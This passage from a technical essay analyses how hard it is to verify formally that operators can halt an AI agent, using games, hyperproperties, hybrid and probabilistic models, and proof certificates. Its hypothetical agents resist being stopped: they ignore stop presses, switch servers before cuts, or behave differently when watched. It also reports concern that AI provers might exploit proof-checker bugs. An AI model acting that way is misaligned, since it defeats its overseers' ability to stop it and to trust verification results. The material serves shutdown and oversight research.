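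In general, the model checker takes all successors of the states in the current set and keeps those that match the new observation. It then computes the attractor in a game whose positions are these sets. A model with N states can have up to 2^N such sets, which is more than 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000 states. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, explain that deciding whether a player can guarantee reaching a goal is P-complete with full observation and EXPTIME-complete (complete for exponential time) without it, even on explicit models.

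Their own algorithm avoids listing all the sets. An operator who can force a halt with some knowledge can also force one with more, so the algorithm stores only the largest sets from which the operator wins. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet, 2026) applies the same idea to games where a player doesn't know how many opponents there are, and computes the least the player must know to win from each position. An operator who doesn't know how many copies of an agent are running has a similar problem.

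If the agent can switch servers before every cut, no fixed plan is certain to work, because the agent might always be on the other server. The operator can instead toss a coin before each cut to choose the server. As long as the agent can't predict the coin, each cut succeeds with probability one half, ten cuts all fail with probability 1/1,024, and the agent eventually halts with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues use a game of this form to show that randomised strategies are more powerful under partial observation. Deciding whether a randomised strategy that wins with probability 1 exists is again EXPTIME-complete.

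Partial observation also makes "has a strategy" ambiguous. Suppose the agent stays on one of two servers, and the operator can't see which and can cut off only one. For each server there is an instruction that would work, but no single instruction works for both. Logicians call this weaker ability *de dicto*. Ability *de re* requires one strategy that works in every state the operator considers possible. The operator needs *de re* ability for the check to be reassuring, because otherwise they may not know which instruction to give.

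### Two operators with different panels

The problem becomes undecidable when two cooperating operators see different things and remember everything they have seen. Alur and colleagues reported this in 2002, relying on an unpublished proof by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea published a proof in 2011 for the requirement that two players can keep a system out of an error state forever (*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*).

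In the proof, the two players simulate a computer with an unlimited tape. A third player's choices produce many possible histories, which represent the squares of the tape and the gaps between them. Each history looks the same as the next one to one of the two players. That player has to make the same move in both, which carries information from each square to its neighbour. Every two steps of the game update the whole tape, which gets longer as the game goes on because the number of histories grows. The two players can avoid the error state forever if and only if the computer never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. The proof works for both kinds of ability.

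Several restrictions make the problem decidable again:

- If the operators have no memory, each has only finitely many strategies. With ten possible panel readings and three actions there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and a program can try every combination.
- If one operator sees everything the other sees, the problem is decidable even with memory. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove this for any number of players whose observations form such a hierarchy, and for all of ATL\*.
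- If all operators see the same panel, they can act as one player, and the single-operator algorithm applies.

Sharing information among operators is good practice anyway, and here it also lets a model checker verify whether they can intervene. The panel must also show whether the agent has halted. Alur and colleagues exclude formulas whose goal the player cannot observe, because they consider such formulas meaningless.

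If exact checking is impossible or takes too much computation, the attractor for full observation still gives a one-sided test. If an operator who sees everything cannot force a halt, one who sees less cannot either. But a positive result doesn't guarantee that an operator who sees less can force a halt, because the strategy may depend on facts that the agent hides.

### The costs on explicit and compact models

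The table gives the cost for each logic. Its compact models are turn-based games whose rules a program can evaluate quickly.

| Logic | Explicit model, fixed formula | Explicit model, formula part of the input | Compact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | NL-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | P-complete | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, single operators with partial observation | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | at most doubly exponential time |
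| ATL\* | P-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy Logic | polynomial time | nonelementary | nonelementary |

On an explicit model, S5 takes much less computation to check than S4, even though no invariant, LTL formula or HyperLTL formula expresses S5. Checking S4 is PSPACE-complete in the size of the model. With full observation, whether the operator can force a halt depends only on the current state, so S5 needs just one bit per state. This bit is the label *stoppable* from the earlier translation of S5 into an invariant, and the attractor computes it. For S4, whether a trace has the required partner depends on the trace's whole sequence of task inputs, so the algorithm has to track sets of states. Under partial observation, checking S5 also takes a lot of computation, for the same reason.

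Cheng placed the branching-time logic CTL in PSPACE for compact models. To check AG EF halt, a machine can go through the states one at a time and run a memory-saving search for a halt from each. ATL is harder because a compact game can simulate a machine with limited memory whose steps are chosen by two opposing players. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that such machines can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. ATL on compact models therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. The same conclusion holds for CTL and invariants only if P and PSPACE differ.

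The complexity class for ATL\* stays the same, because replacing N with 2ⁿ in the bound N^(2^O(f)) still gives a doubly exponential number. With 20 Boolean variables and one operator who sees only part of the state, the number of possible knowledge sets has more than 300,000 digits.

Decision diagrams work for games, as they do for reachability, because a tool can compute each round of the attractor for whole sets of states. Alur and colleagues describe a tool, MOCHA, that does this for ATL. If players move simultaneously instead of in turns, computing even a single round can be PSPACE-hard or worse on a compact model.

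### Comparing traces and strategies together

HyperLTL can compare traces but cannot mention strategies, and ATL\* can mention strategies but cannot compare the outcome of one game with another trace. HyperATL\*, which Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *HyperATL\**, introduced, does both. The formula ⟨⟨op⟩⟩π. φ means that the operator has a strategy such that every trace π it allows satisfies φ. A version of S4 in which the operator doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation is

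∀π. ⟨⟨op⟩⟩π′. G (task_π ↔ task_π′) → F (stop_π′ ∧ F halt_π′)

For every trace, the operator must be able to press stop and force a halt in any second execution with the same task inputs. System B violates this because its agent can ignore every press.

An example by Beutner and Finkbeiner shows how "there is a trace" differs from "there is a strategy". A scheduler passes each secret number to one of two subprograms. One leaks information when the number is odd, and the other leaks when it is even. For any sequence of numbers fixed in advance, some schedule leaks nothing, so the system satisfies generalised noninterference. A real scheduler has to choose a subprogram before the next number is known, so it cannot prevent leaks.

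Each quantifier over strategies can add two exponentials, because the algorithm has to make an automaton deterministic, as for ATL\*. The formula above has one such quantifier after one ordinary quantifier. Checking it is PSPACE-complete in the size of the model, as it is for S4, and 2-EXPSPACE-complete in the length of the formula, one exponential more than for S4. The earlier ∀∃∀ version of S4, which fixes the whole pattern of presses in advance, needs memory exponential in the size of the model. It is therefore easier to verify that an operator can intervene if the operator may react to the agent than if they have to follow a fixed plan. Beutner and Finkbeiner's prototype for part of the logic handles only small systems.

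HyperATL\* fixes one trace at a time, which keeps model checking decidable. But it cannot express that the operator has one way of supervising the agent that makes all the resulting traces together satisfy S3. Beutner and Finkbeiner point out that model checking would be undecidable for any logic that can express such requirements in general.

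## What happens to the cost when the model is compact, continuous, probabilistic or approximate?

Most of the complexity results for HyperLTL so far assume an explicit, finite model that matches the system exactly. But a world model for an AI agent would have to be compact, would probably contain continuous quantities and probabilities, and would simplify the real world. These features can affect the computation needed for verification more than the choice of specification does.

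### Compact models

Clarkson and colleagues showed that the memory needed to check a fixed formula with k ≥ 1 quantifier alternations is bounded by k − 1 stacked exponentials in the number of states. A compact model with n Boolean variables can have 2ⁿ states, so the bound becomes k stacked exponentials in n.

| Requirement, with the formula fixed | Explicit model | Compact model |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 and S3 | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
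| S4 | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| stricter S4 (k = 2) | EXPSPACE-complete | within 2-EXPSPACE |

With 100 variables, a search for a violation of S3 has to store a pair of states, which takes 200 bits. For S4, the general algorithm has to store a state of the complement automaton, which takes about 4 × 10³² bits if the automaton for the formula's body has three states.

If the formula is part of the input, a compact model doesn't add an exponential. As with LTL, a formula of length f increases 2ⁿ only to about 2ⁿ⁺ᶠ. HyperLTL with k alternations is therefore k-EXPSPACE-complete on both explicit and compact models.

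*Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (Masopust and Yin, 2017) shows the same increase for opacity, the security requirement that an observer can never be sure the system is in a secret state. Like S4, opacity has the form ∀∃: for every run that ends in a secret state, another run must look the same to the observer and end in a state that isn't secret. Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete for a single automaton and EXPSPACE-complete for a system composed of modules.

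The proof builds a binary counter from small modules. Each module has six states and stores one bit, and n of them together count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. A hundred modules have only 600 states between them but count to about 10³⁰. Such a counter can pick out the same square of a computer's tape in two successive snapshots, even if the tape has 2ⁿ squares. This lets the system generate every visible sequence that contains a mistake in the computation. It can then generate all visible sequences exactly when no accepting computation exists.

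The complexity drops back to PSPACE if every event hidden from the observer is private to one module. The observer can then work out the possible states of each module separately. For ten modules with six states each, this takes 60 bits, whereas recording which combinations are possible can take about 60 million (6¹⁰). Hidden messages between an AI system's components would violate this condition, so making them visible to the operator could make verification easier.

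### Continuous quantities and unlimited memory

A hybrid automaton combines a finite graph of modes with real-valued variables. In each mode, differential equations determine how the variables change, and conditions on the variables determine when the automaton may switch modes. According to *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), even simple reachability questions are undecidable for hybrid automata in general. Therefore, no algorithm can check S1 on every hybrid automaton.

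The difficulty arises because a single real number can store unlimited information. A program with two counters can simulate any computer if it can increase them, decrease them and test whether they are zero. A hybrid automaton can represent a counter with value c as x = 2⁻ᶜ. To add one to the counter, it halves x. It does this by entering a mode where x falls at rate 1 while a second variable y rises from 0 at rate ½, and leaving that mode when x reaches 0. If x started at ¼, y is now ⅛. If *link* is false only in the mode that represents the computer's final state, an algorithm that could always check S1 would solve the halting problem.

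Reachability is decidable for some restricted classes of automata. In a timed automaton, all variables are clocks that run at the same speed and can be reset to zero. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) reports that reachability is PSPACE-complete for timed automata with at least three clocks. It is also PSPACE-complete for initialised rectangular automata, where fixed intervals limit all rates and values, and a variable must be reset whenever its rate changes. Reachability is undecidable without this reset rule, which the halving trick breaks because y has to keep its value after it stops rising.

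*On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that a time limit makes reachability decidable for rectangular automata whose rates are never negative, but not for those whose rates can have either sign. An automaton can still change modes any number of times within the limit, because each mode can last half as long as the one before.

Verifying programs with unlimited integers or memory is undecidable, even without differential equations. A program that runs another program P and then disables the stop channel violates S1 if and only if P halts, so checking S1 for all such programs would require solving the halting problem. A real computer has finitely many states, but one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion possible states, so verification tools usually treat memory as infinite.

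Undecidability only rules out an algorithm that settles every case. Many systems have a simple proof of safety, and for continuous systems it often takes the form of a barrier certificate, which Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced in 2004. Suppose x is the load on the stop channel, which starts at 1 or less, and the channel fails if the load reaches 2. The load changes at rate u − x, where the agent chooses u between 0 and 1. Let B(x) = x − 1.5. This function has three useful properties:

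- B is negative at the start.
- B is positive wherever the channel fails.
- Whenever B is 0, it is falling, because x is 1.5 and changes at a rate of at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

The load can therefore never rise above 1.5, whatever the agent does. The condition "x is at most 1.5" acts as an inductive invariant, so the proof doesn't require solving the differential equation.

If the differential equations contain only polynomials, a numerical solver can search for a certificate B that is a polynomial of a chosen degree. A polynomial of degree 4 has 1,001 coefficients in ten variables and about 4.6 million in a hundred. If the solver finds no certificate, the system may still be safe.

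Another approach is to accept slightly imprecise answers. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed in 2012 that many questions about real numbers become decidable if the algorithm may treat constraints as satisfied when they hold to within a tolerance δ. The algorithm answers either that the system cannot reach a bad state, or that it could if every constraint were loosened by δ. With δ = 0.01, if the load can rise to 1.995 but no higher, both answers are allowed. A "safe" answer is always exact, and an engineer would probably want a warning about a system that comes so close to failure.

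The tolerance also stops the encoding of counters from working, because all counter values from 7 upwards correspond to numbers within 0.008 of each other, and the algorithm doesn't have to tell them apart. The method requires limits on the variables, the time and the number of mode changes. Within those limits, such questions are NP-complete for common functions like polynomials and sines, and PSPACE-complete for a large class of differential equations.

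### Probabilities

A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent chooses actions and chance determines the next state with known probabilities. A verifier can compute the lowest probability with which a requirement holds, whatever the agent chooses. Suppose that after a press of stop, the agent has two options:

- It can try to halt at once, which works with probability 0.99 and otherwise leaves it where it was.
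- It can finish its current step first. It then halts with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses contact for good.

The lowest probability p of eventually halting satisfies p = min(0.99 + 0.01p, 0.9), so p is 0.9. A larger model has one such equation for each state, and linear programming solves them in time polynomial in the model's size.

For an LTL requirement, the verifier combines the model with an automaton for the formula. As with ATL\*, the automaton generally has to be deterministic, and its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The complexity of probabilistic verification*, proved that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete and can be solved in time polynomial in the model and doubly exponential in the formula. If the model contains only chance and no choices, the time is linear in the model and exponential in the formula, and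 the problem is in PSPACE.

If whoever chooses the actions sees only part of the state, even basic questions can become undecidable. Suppose an operator wants a plan that halts an agent with probability above 0.9, with no time limit. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always determine whether such a plan exists, or even approximate the best achievable probability. If the agent is hiding on one of two servers, the operator must track the probability of each location, a real number that can take infinitely many values as observations come in.

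Whether the operator can halt the agent with probability 1 is still decidable, because the answer depends only on which states are possible. The question for the threshold of 0.9 also becomes decidable if there is a deadline, because there are then only finitely many plans to consider.

Some comparisons are also easier to state well with probabilities. An agent that takes a consequential action with probability 0.01 when watched and 0.99 when unwatched can satisfy the tolerant version of "the agent behaves in the same way whether or not anybody is observing it", because both outcomes are possible in both settings. The strict version, S3, rejects this agent, but it also rejects one that tosses a fair coin in both settings. A better requirement is that the probabilities of the action in the two settings be equal, or differ by at most a small amount.

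Finkbeiner lists several logics that can express such probabilistic hyperproperties, including HyperPCTL and PHL. Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour introduced HyperPCTL in 2018 for models in which chance alone determines each step. Its quantifiers range over starting states, so a model checker can try every combination. Comparing two runs of a model with N states means examining N² pairs of states, so the running time is polynomial in N for a fixed formula.

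When the model also contains choices, the logic needs quantifiers over policies. In 2020 Ábrahám and colleagues proved that model checking is then undecidable if policies may use memory and randomness. It is decidable if policies must always choose the same action in the same state, because a finite model has only finitely many such policies. But a model with 20 states and three actions in each has 3²⁰ of them, or about 3.5 billion. A proof for these policies doesn't cover an agent that remembers its past. Model checking for PHL is also undecidable in general.

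### Neural networks as components

If a neural network chooses the agent's actions, the model has to include the network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying simple input–output properties is NP-complete for networks of units that compute max(0, z). The problem is in NP because, given a list of which units are on in a violation, one can check it by solving linear inequalities. They tested their tool, Reluplex, on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 of these units, which allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off.

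Later tools handle much larger networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, can work on convolutional networks with millions of parameters. Since 2022 the competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The properties checked usually concern very small changes to one given image, which leave most units fixed on or off. The difficulty depends more on how many units can still switch than on the size of the network. Even so, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

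These results also concern a single pass through the network. To check what an agent does over 100 steps, a verifier can chain 100 copies of the network and combine them with a model of the agent's surroundings. For a 300-unit network, the copies contain 30,000 units in total, and small errors in the verifier's bounds can accumulate from step to step.

α,β-CROWN and similar tools avoid trying most combinations of on and off by replacing each unit with a simpler approximation. If z lies between −1 and 1, they can allow any output between max(0, z) and the straight line (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the real output is 0, but the approximation allows anything up to 0.5. If no output that the approximation allows is bad, the real network has no bad output either.

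### Why an overapproximation can falsely satisfy S4

An overapproximation is a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. If it satisfies an invariant, an LTL formula or a HyperLTL formula with only "for all" quantifiers, so does the real system, because removing traces cannot break such a requirement. Engineers can therefore leave out details that they don't know or that would make the model too large. This inference doesn't work for S4, because the partner trace that S4 requires might exist only in the simplified model.

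In system H, the agent obeys the stop button only if a hidden bit is on, and this bit is always off. The system starts in *running*, labelled {link, task}, where it can stay or move to *pressed*, labelled {link, task, stop}. From *pressed* it always returns to *running*. No trace contains a halt, so S4 fails.

An engineer who leaves the hidden bit out of the model has to allow for both responses to the button. The simplified model H⁺ therefore has a third state, *halted*, labelled {link, task, halt}, which it can enter from *pressed* and never leaves. H⁺ satisfies S4 because the task input is on at every step of every trace, so the trace *running, pressed, halted, halted, …* is a suitable partner for all of them. A proof that H⁺ satisfies S4 would be correct, but the real agent never halts.

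The weakest reading of S5 has the same problem, because every reachable state of H⁺ has some path to a halt, while no state of H does. The stronger reading, which requires the operator to have a strategy, correctly fails in H⁺ because the agent can choose to ignore the button. But a simplified model can falsely satisfy that reading too if it adds options for the operator, such as a power switch that doesn't exist.

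An overapproximation can also violate S4 when the real system satisfies it. System E satisfies S4 without its *idle* state but violates it with *idle*, so a simplified model that adds *idle* would cause a false alarm. So for S4, neither a positive nor a negative result on an overapproximation carries over to the real system.

Computer security researchers found the same problem when they developed systems by refinement, which starts from an abstract design and removes options until only an implementation remains. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) credits a 1989 paper with discussing it and gives a small example. A system has two public events, l₁ and l₂, and a secret event h. Each can occur at most once, in any order, so the public events reveal nothing about h. Suppose a designer then allows l₂ only after l₁ or h. Anyone who sees l₂ without l₁ before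 it now knows that h has occurred, although the designer has only removed behaviours.

Clarkson and Schneider showed that a hyperproperty survives refinement exactly when every subset of an acceptable set of traces is also acceptable. S3 meets this condition. Generalised noninterference doesn't, because for any two traces it requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, and refinement might remove that third trace.

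Mantel's remedy is to adjust the refinement. If the designer forbids l₂ at the start, one of Mantel's refinement operators also forbids it after h alone, because the observer cannot distinguish these two situations. Then l₂ can occur only after l₁, and the system is secure again. A second operator keeps l₂ enabled in both situations. These operators help a designer who can change the system, but a verifier has to check the system as given.

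### Combining two approximations

A verifier can prove S4 without an exact model by using an overapproximation, which contains every trace the system might have, and an underapproximation, which contains only traces the system certainly has.

- If every trace of the overapproximation has a partner in the underapproximation, S4 holds.
- If some trace of the underapproximation has no partner in the overapproximation, S4 fails.
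- Otherwise, the verifier needs more precise models.

For system H, the trace that ends in *halted* belongs to the overapproximation but not to the underapproximation, so the verifier cannot prove S4. It can't refute S4 either until an engineer restores the hidden bit to the overapproximation, which removes the false halt. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* points out that an underapproximation alone is not enough for a refutation. The same limit applies to recorded runs.

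*Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* applies this idea to programs with unlimited data. Its tool, HyPA, groups the program's infinitely many states by whether a few chosen conditions hold, such as a variable having the same value in two copies of the program (x₁ = x₂). It then solves the game in which an opponent moves π and a defender moves π′. The opponent may make any move that the grouping allows. The defender may move to a group only if such a move exists from every concrete state in the current group, whatever the opponent does. In system H, the defender could not move from *pressed* to *halted*, because no concrete state allows that move.

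HyPA can also let the opponent's program run ahead to the next point of comparison before the defender chooses, which gives the defender limited knowledge of the future that the ordinary game lacks. If the defender wins this game, the real program meets the requirement. A loss doesn't show that the program violates it, because the conditions may have been too coarse or the defender may have needed to see further ahead.

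HyPA verified all 15 test problems of the form ∀∃, 14 in under 30 seconds. The largest took 113 seconds and had an abstract game of size 34,793. A version that built the whole game in advance exceeded the five-minute limit on seven of the problems. All the programs were very small.

*Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability* (2023) translates a class of ∀∃ requirements on infinite-state systems into constrained Horn clauses, a restricted form of logical implication for which efficient solvers already exist. These solvers can search for the necessary invariants themselves, and the paper reports that the method is orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools. However, the underlying problem is undecidable, so the solvers may run forever without finding an answer.

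## Can proof certificates and AI provers get round the bounds?

The bounds so far apply to algorithms that must decide every case without help. A verifier could instead use an AI system to search for a proof and a small, trusted program to check it. Nobody would then have to trust the AI or know how it found the proof. The verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose could work this way. Whether this avoids the bounds depends on how long the proofs have to be.

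### Certificates beyond inductive invariants

An inductive invariant can certify S1, but S2 also requires something to happen eventually, so its certificate needs a ranking function as well. This function assigns a whole number to each reachable pair of model state and automaton state. The number never rises along an execution, and it falls at every step into a pair that the execution must not visit infinitely often.

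For system A and the automaton that looks for an ignored press, four pairs are reachable:

| Pair | Next pairs | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| running, *waiting* | (running, *waiting*), (pressed, *waiting*) | 1 |
| pressed, *waiting* | (halted, *waiting*), (halted, *ignored*) | 1 |
| halted, *waiting* | (halted, *waiting*) | 1 |
| halted, *ignored* | none | 0 |

A trace violates S2 only if it visits pairs with *ignored* infinitely often. Each such visit lowers the rank, which cannot fall below 0, so S2 holds. In system B, the pair (running, *ignored*) leads to itself, so its rank would have to be smaller than itself, and no certificate exists. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) uses an equivalent annotation that counts upwards, recording how many forbidden visits a path can have made so far.

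For a "for all, there exists" requirement such as S4, the certificate contains a strategy for choosing π′ and a proof that the strategy works. With the strategy supplied, the remaining check has no quantifier alternation. Coenen and colleagues show that, for a fixed formula, this check needs memory only logarithmic in the combined size of the system and the strategy.

Without its *idle* state, system E satisfies S4. One suitable strategy moves π′ from *busy* to *pressed* to *stopped*, whatever π does. The rest of the certificate is a list of six pairs, with the state of π first:

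- (busy, busy), with rank 2
- (busy, pressed) and (pressed, pressed), with rank 1
- (busy, stopped), (pressed, stopped) and (stopped, stopped), with rank 0

The checker confirms that the starting pair is on the list and that every move of π, together with the strategy's reply, leads to another pair on the list. It also confirms that the task inputs agree in every pair and that the rank falls at each step until it reaches 0, by which time the operator has pressed stop on π′ and the agent has halted.

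Finding a strategy can take far more computation than checking it. Coenen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a strategy exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, and their upper bound on the strategy's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Their tool uses a solver to search for a strategy and its annotation together, allowing the strategy one state, then two, and so on. Correnson and Finkbeiner point out that in a handwritten proof, a mistake in a strategy fixed in advance may be discovered only near the end. Their method starts with the initial pair and adds others as the proof needs them.

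Some true requirements have no winning strategy because π′ depends on the future of π, so the certificate also needs prophecies. Coenen and colleagues wrote prophecies as temporal formulas, which are not always enough. In their counterexample, π′ has to show from the start whether π will first drop a signal at an even or an odd step, but temporal formulas cannot distinguish even steps from odd ones. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) uses automata instead and proves that finitely many prophecies are always enough for a ∀∃ formula on a finite model.

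If the formula's body is a safety property, the construction has one prophecy for each combination of a model state and an automaton state. The prophecy is true when the future of π has a partner starting from that combination, so the defender can safely move to any combination whose prophecy is true. But the certificate must also show that every π makes some prophecy true at the first move, which is equivalent to the original requirement. So although the prophecies always exist, proving that they work can be as hard as the original problem.

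### Why some true statements have no short certificate

In the abstract, a proof system is a checking program that reads an instance (a model and a formula) and a proposed certificate, then accepts or rejects. It is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a false instance. Suppose the checker runs in time polynomial in the length of what it reads, and every true instance has a certificate of length polynomial in the size of the instance. Three steps follow:

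1. A machine that can guess could write down the certificate and run the checker, so the verification problem would be in NP.
2. Checking S1 or S2 on compact models is PSPACE-complete, and so is checking S4 on explicit models. If any of these problems were in NP, every problem in PSPACE would be too, and the two classes would be equal.
3. Checking HyperLTL formulas with one alternation is EXPSPACE-complete when the formula is part of the input. If this problem were in NP, EXPSPACE would be no larger than PSPACE, which contradicts the space hierarchy theorem.

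Theorists think that NP and PSPACE differ, but nobody has proved it. If they were equal, there would be a short proof of who wins any game with a polynomial number of moves, even though a winning strategy may have to cover exponentially many sequences of replies. The second step therefore gives strong evidence that short certificates don't always exist. The third gives a proof that, in any sound proof system with an efficient checker, some true instances with one alternation have no certificate of polynomial length.

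A similar argument shows how long certificates must sometimes be. If every true instance of size n had a certificate of length at most ℓ, a program could try every candidate up to that length in turn, reusing the same memory, and would need only memory polynomial in n + ℓ. Since the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, ℓ must sometimes be exponential in some power of n. For example, if the shortest certificate had 2^(n/10) symbols, an instance of 1,000 symbols would need a certificate of about 10³⁰ symbols.

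With k quantifier alternations, the required certificate length is a tower of k exponentials. For full HyperLTL, no tower of fixed height bounds the certificate length. If one did, trying every certificate up to that length would solve a nonelementary problem with elementary memory, which is impossible.

Stronger axioms can shorten individual proofs, but the argument applies to every sound system whose proofs a program can check. It also applies to systems like Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, where a short proof can make the checker run a long computation. The lower bound then applies to checking time instead of proof length.

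The second step needs a small correction when the certificate is an inductive invariant written as a Boolean formula, because checking it requires a SAT solver rather than just a polynomial-time algorithm. If every true invariant had a short inductive invariant that proved it, PSPACE would equal the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which theorists also consider very unlikely.

S4 has short certificates on explicit models whenever the defender has a winning strategy. For a fixed formula, the game has polynomially many positions, and the certificate only needs to give a reply and a rank for each. So when S4 is true, it may lack a short certificate only if π′ depends on the future of π.

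A checker that can question the prover can verify more than one that only reads a written certificate. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a sufficiently powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true instance of a PSPACE problem by answering randomly chosen questions. No prover has more than a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false instance. This could in principle work for S1 on a compact model, but computing the answers may take the prover exponential time. A single prover cannot do the same for EXPSPACE-complete problems, because every problem that can be checked this way is in PSPACE.

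### One system is not an infinite family

Like the bounds on time and memory, the bounds on certificate length concern infinitely many instances, so they don't set a minimum for the one system a developer has to verify. A checker could even have the right answers for any finite list of systems built in.

Developers can also choose a design that has a short proof. Suppose a controller has a 100-bit counter that starts at 0, rises by two at each step and returns to 0 after its highest value. The stop channel fails if the counter is ever odd. The controller has 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) reachable states, but a program can check almost instantly that "the counter is even" is an inductive invariant.

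Engineers would normally keep a safety controller much simpler than the models in the lower-bound proofs. Large neural networks are a less favourable case, because ordinary training doesn't select for networks whose behaviour has a short proof.

A prover can fail on a true statement for two reasons. The statement may have a short proof that is hard to find among an enormous number of candidates, or even its shortest proof may be too long to write down or check. Better provers help with the search and may find a much shorter proof than anybody expected, but they can't help when even the shortest proof is too long.

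### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean long. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two tools also confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

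The checks took little time for the proof's size. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that the exported proof filled 61.6 gigabytes. One checker, con-leche, accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds using 64 parallel threads, and another took about 28 minutes using 80.

The checker itself must also be reliable. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks all Lean proofs, and in other checkers. AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some users worried that an AI prover might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but built con-leche, a proof checker, as a safeguard. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a proof of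 a false statement.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that within days, on 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and passed all of Rubinstein's checks. The first proof found can therefore be far longer than the shortest one.

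An earlier project shows an even larger difference. It proved the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 10⁸, which covers finitely many of the numbers that the hypothesis describes. The project's announcement, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on 13 November, gives the proof's length as 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines. Building it took more than 240,000 hours of processor time. The 76,000-line proof of the full theorem immediately implies this limited result.

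AI provers have solved other famous problems in this form. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and formulated its results fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

### AI-written proofs about programs

Program verification is closer to what a safety verifier would do. *AlgoVeri* (2026), which introduces one of the benchmarks in the table, divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and the formal proof that connects them. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested EasyProver, a system in which copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, with no additional training, divide up the search for a Lean proof. The table gives their results on four benchmarks, beside earlier results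 they collected from other studies. EasyProver's figures count a task as resolved if the system proves or refutes the statement, while the earlier figures count only proofs.

| Benchmark | Resolved by EasyProver | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 of 189 | 4.9% (2025) |
| *AlgoVeri* | 77 of 77 | 62.3% (2026) |
| NTP4VC, from industrial verification | 597 of 600 | 3.0% (2026) |
| CLEVER | 113 of the 143 tasks that could run | 54.0% of all 161 (2026) |

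EasyProver also proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition mathematics.

Because these benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one, AEGIS. An AI writes solutions to programming puzzles in the language Rust, and another tool translates them into Lean. The proofs must handle details such as numbers that overflow their storage and list positions that don't exist. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of those about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that gave a full contract for the program.

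One proof is about a 67-line program that splits a list into the values at even and odd positions, sorts each part and puts them back together. It shows that the program always finishes successfully and returns a list of the same length, but not that it sorts correctly. For the first loop, the AI chose the invariant that after i values, one part contains (i + 1)/2 of them and the other i/2, both rounded down. It also chose a ranking function, a number that falls at each step, which here is the count of values still to process. The invariant and the ranking function are the two parts of the certificate for S2.

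The median proof file has 104 lines. The longest of the 1,054 proofs has 1,167 lines, for a program of 55 lines. That proof compares two executions of the program, as a check of S3 would.

In all these cases, the hard part was finding the proof. Ganguly and colleagues give an example where the successful proof step took about 30 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while the record of all the attempts took about 30,000. On the hardest problems, a single run used more than 300 subagents. The rise from 3% to 99.5% on NTP4VC shows that AI provers can now find short proofs that they could not find at the start of 2026. It is not evidence about statements whose shortest proof is infeasibly long, because no prover could have solved those.

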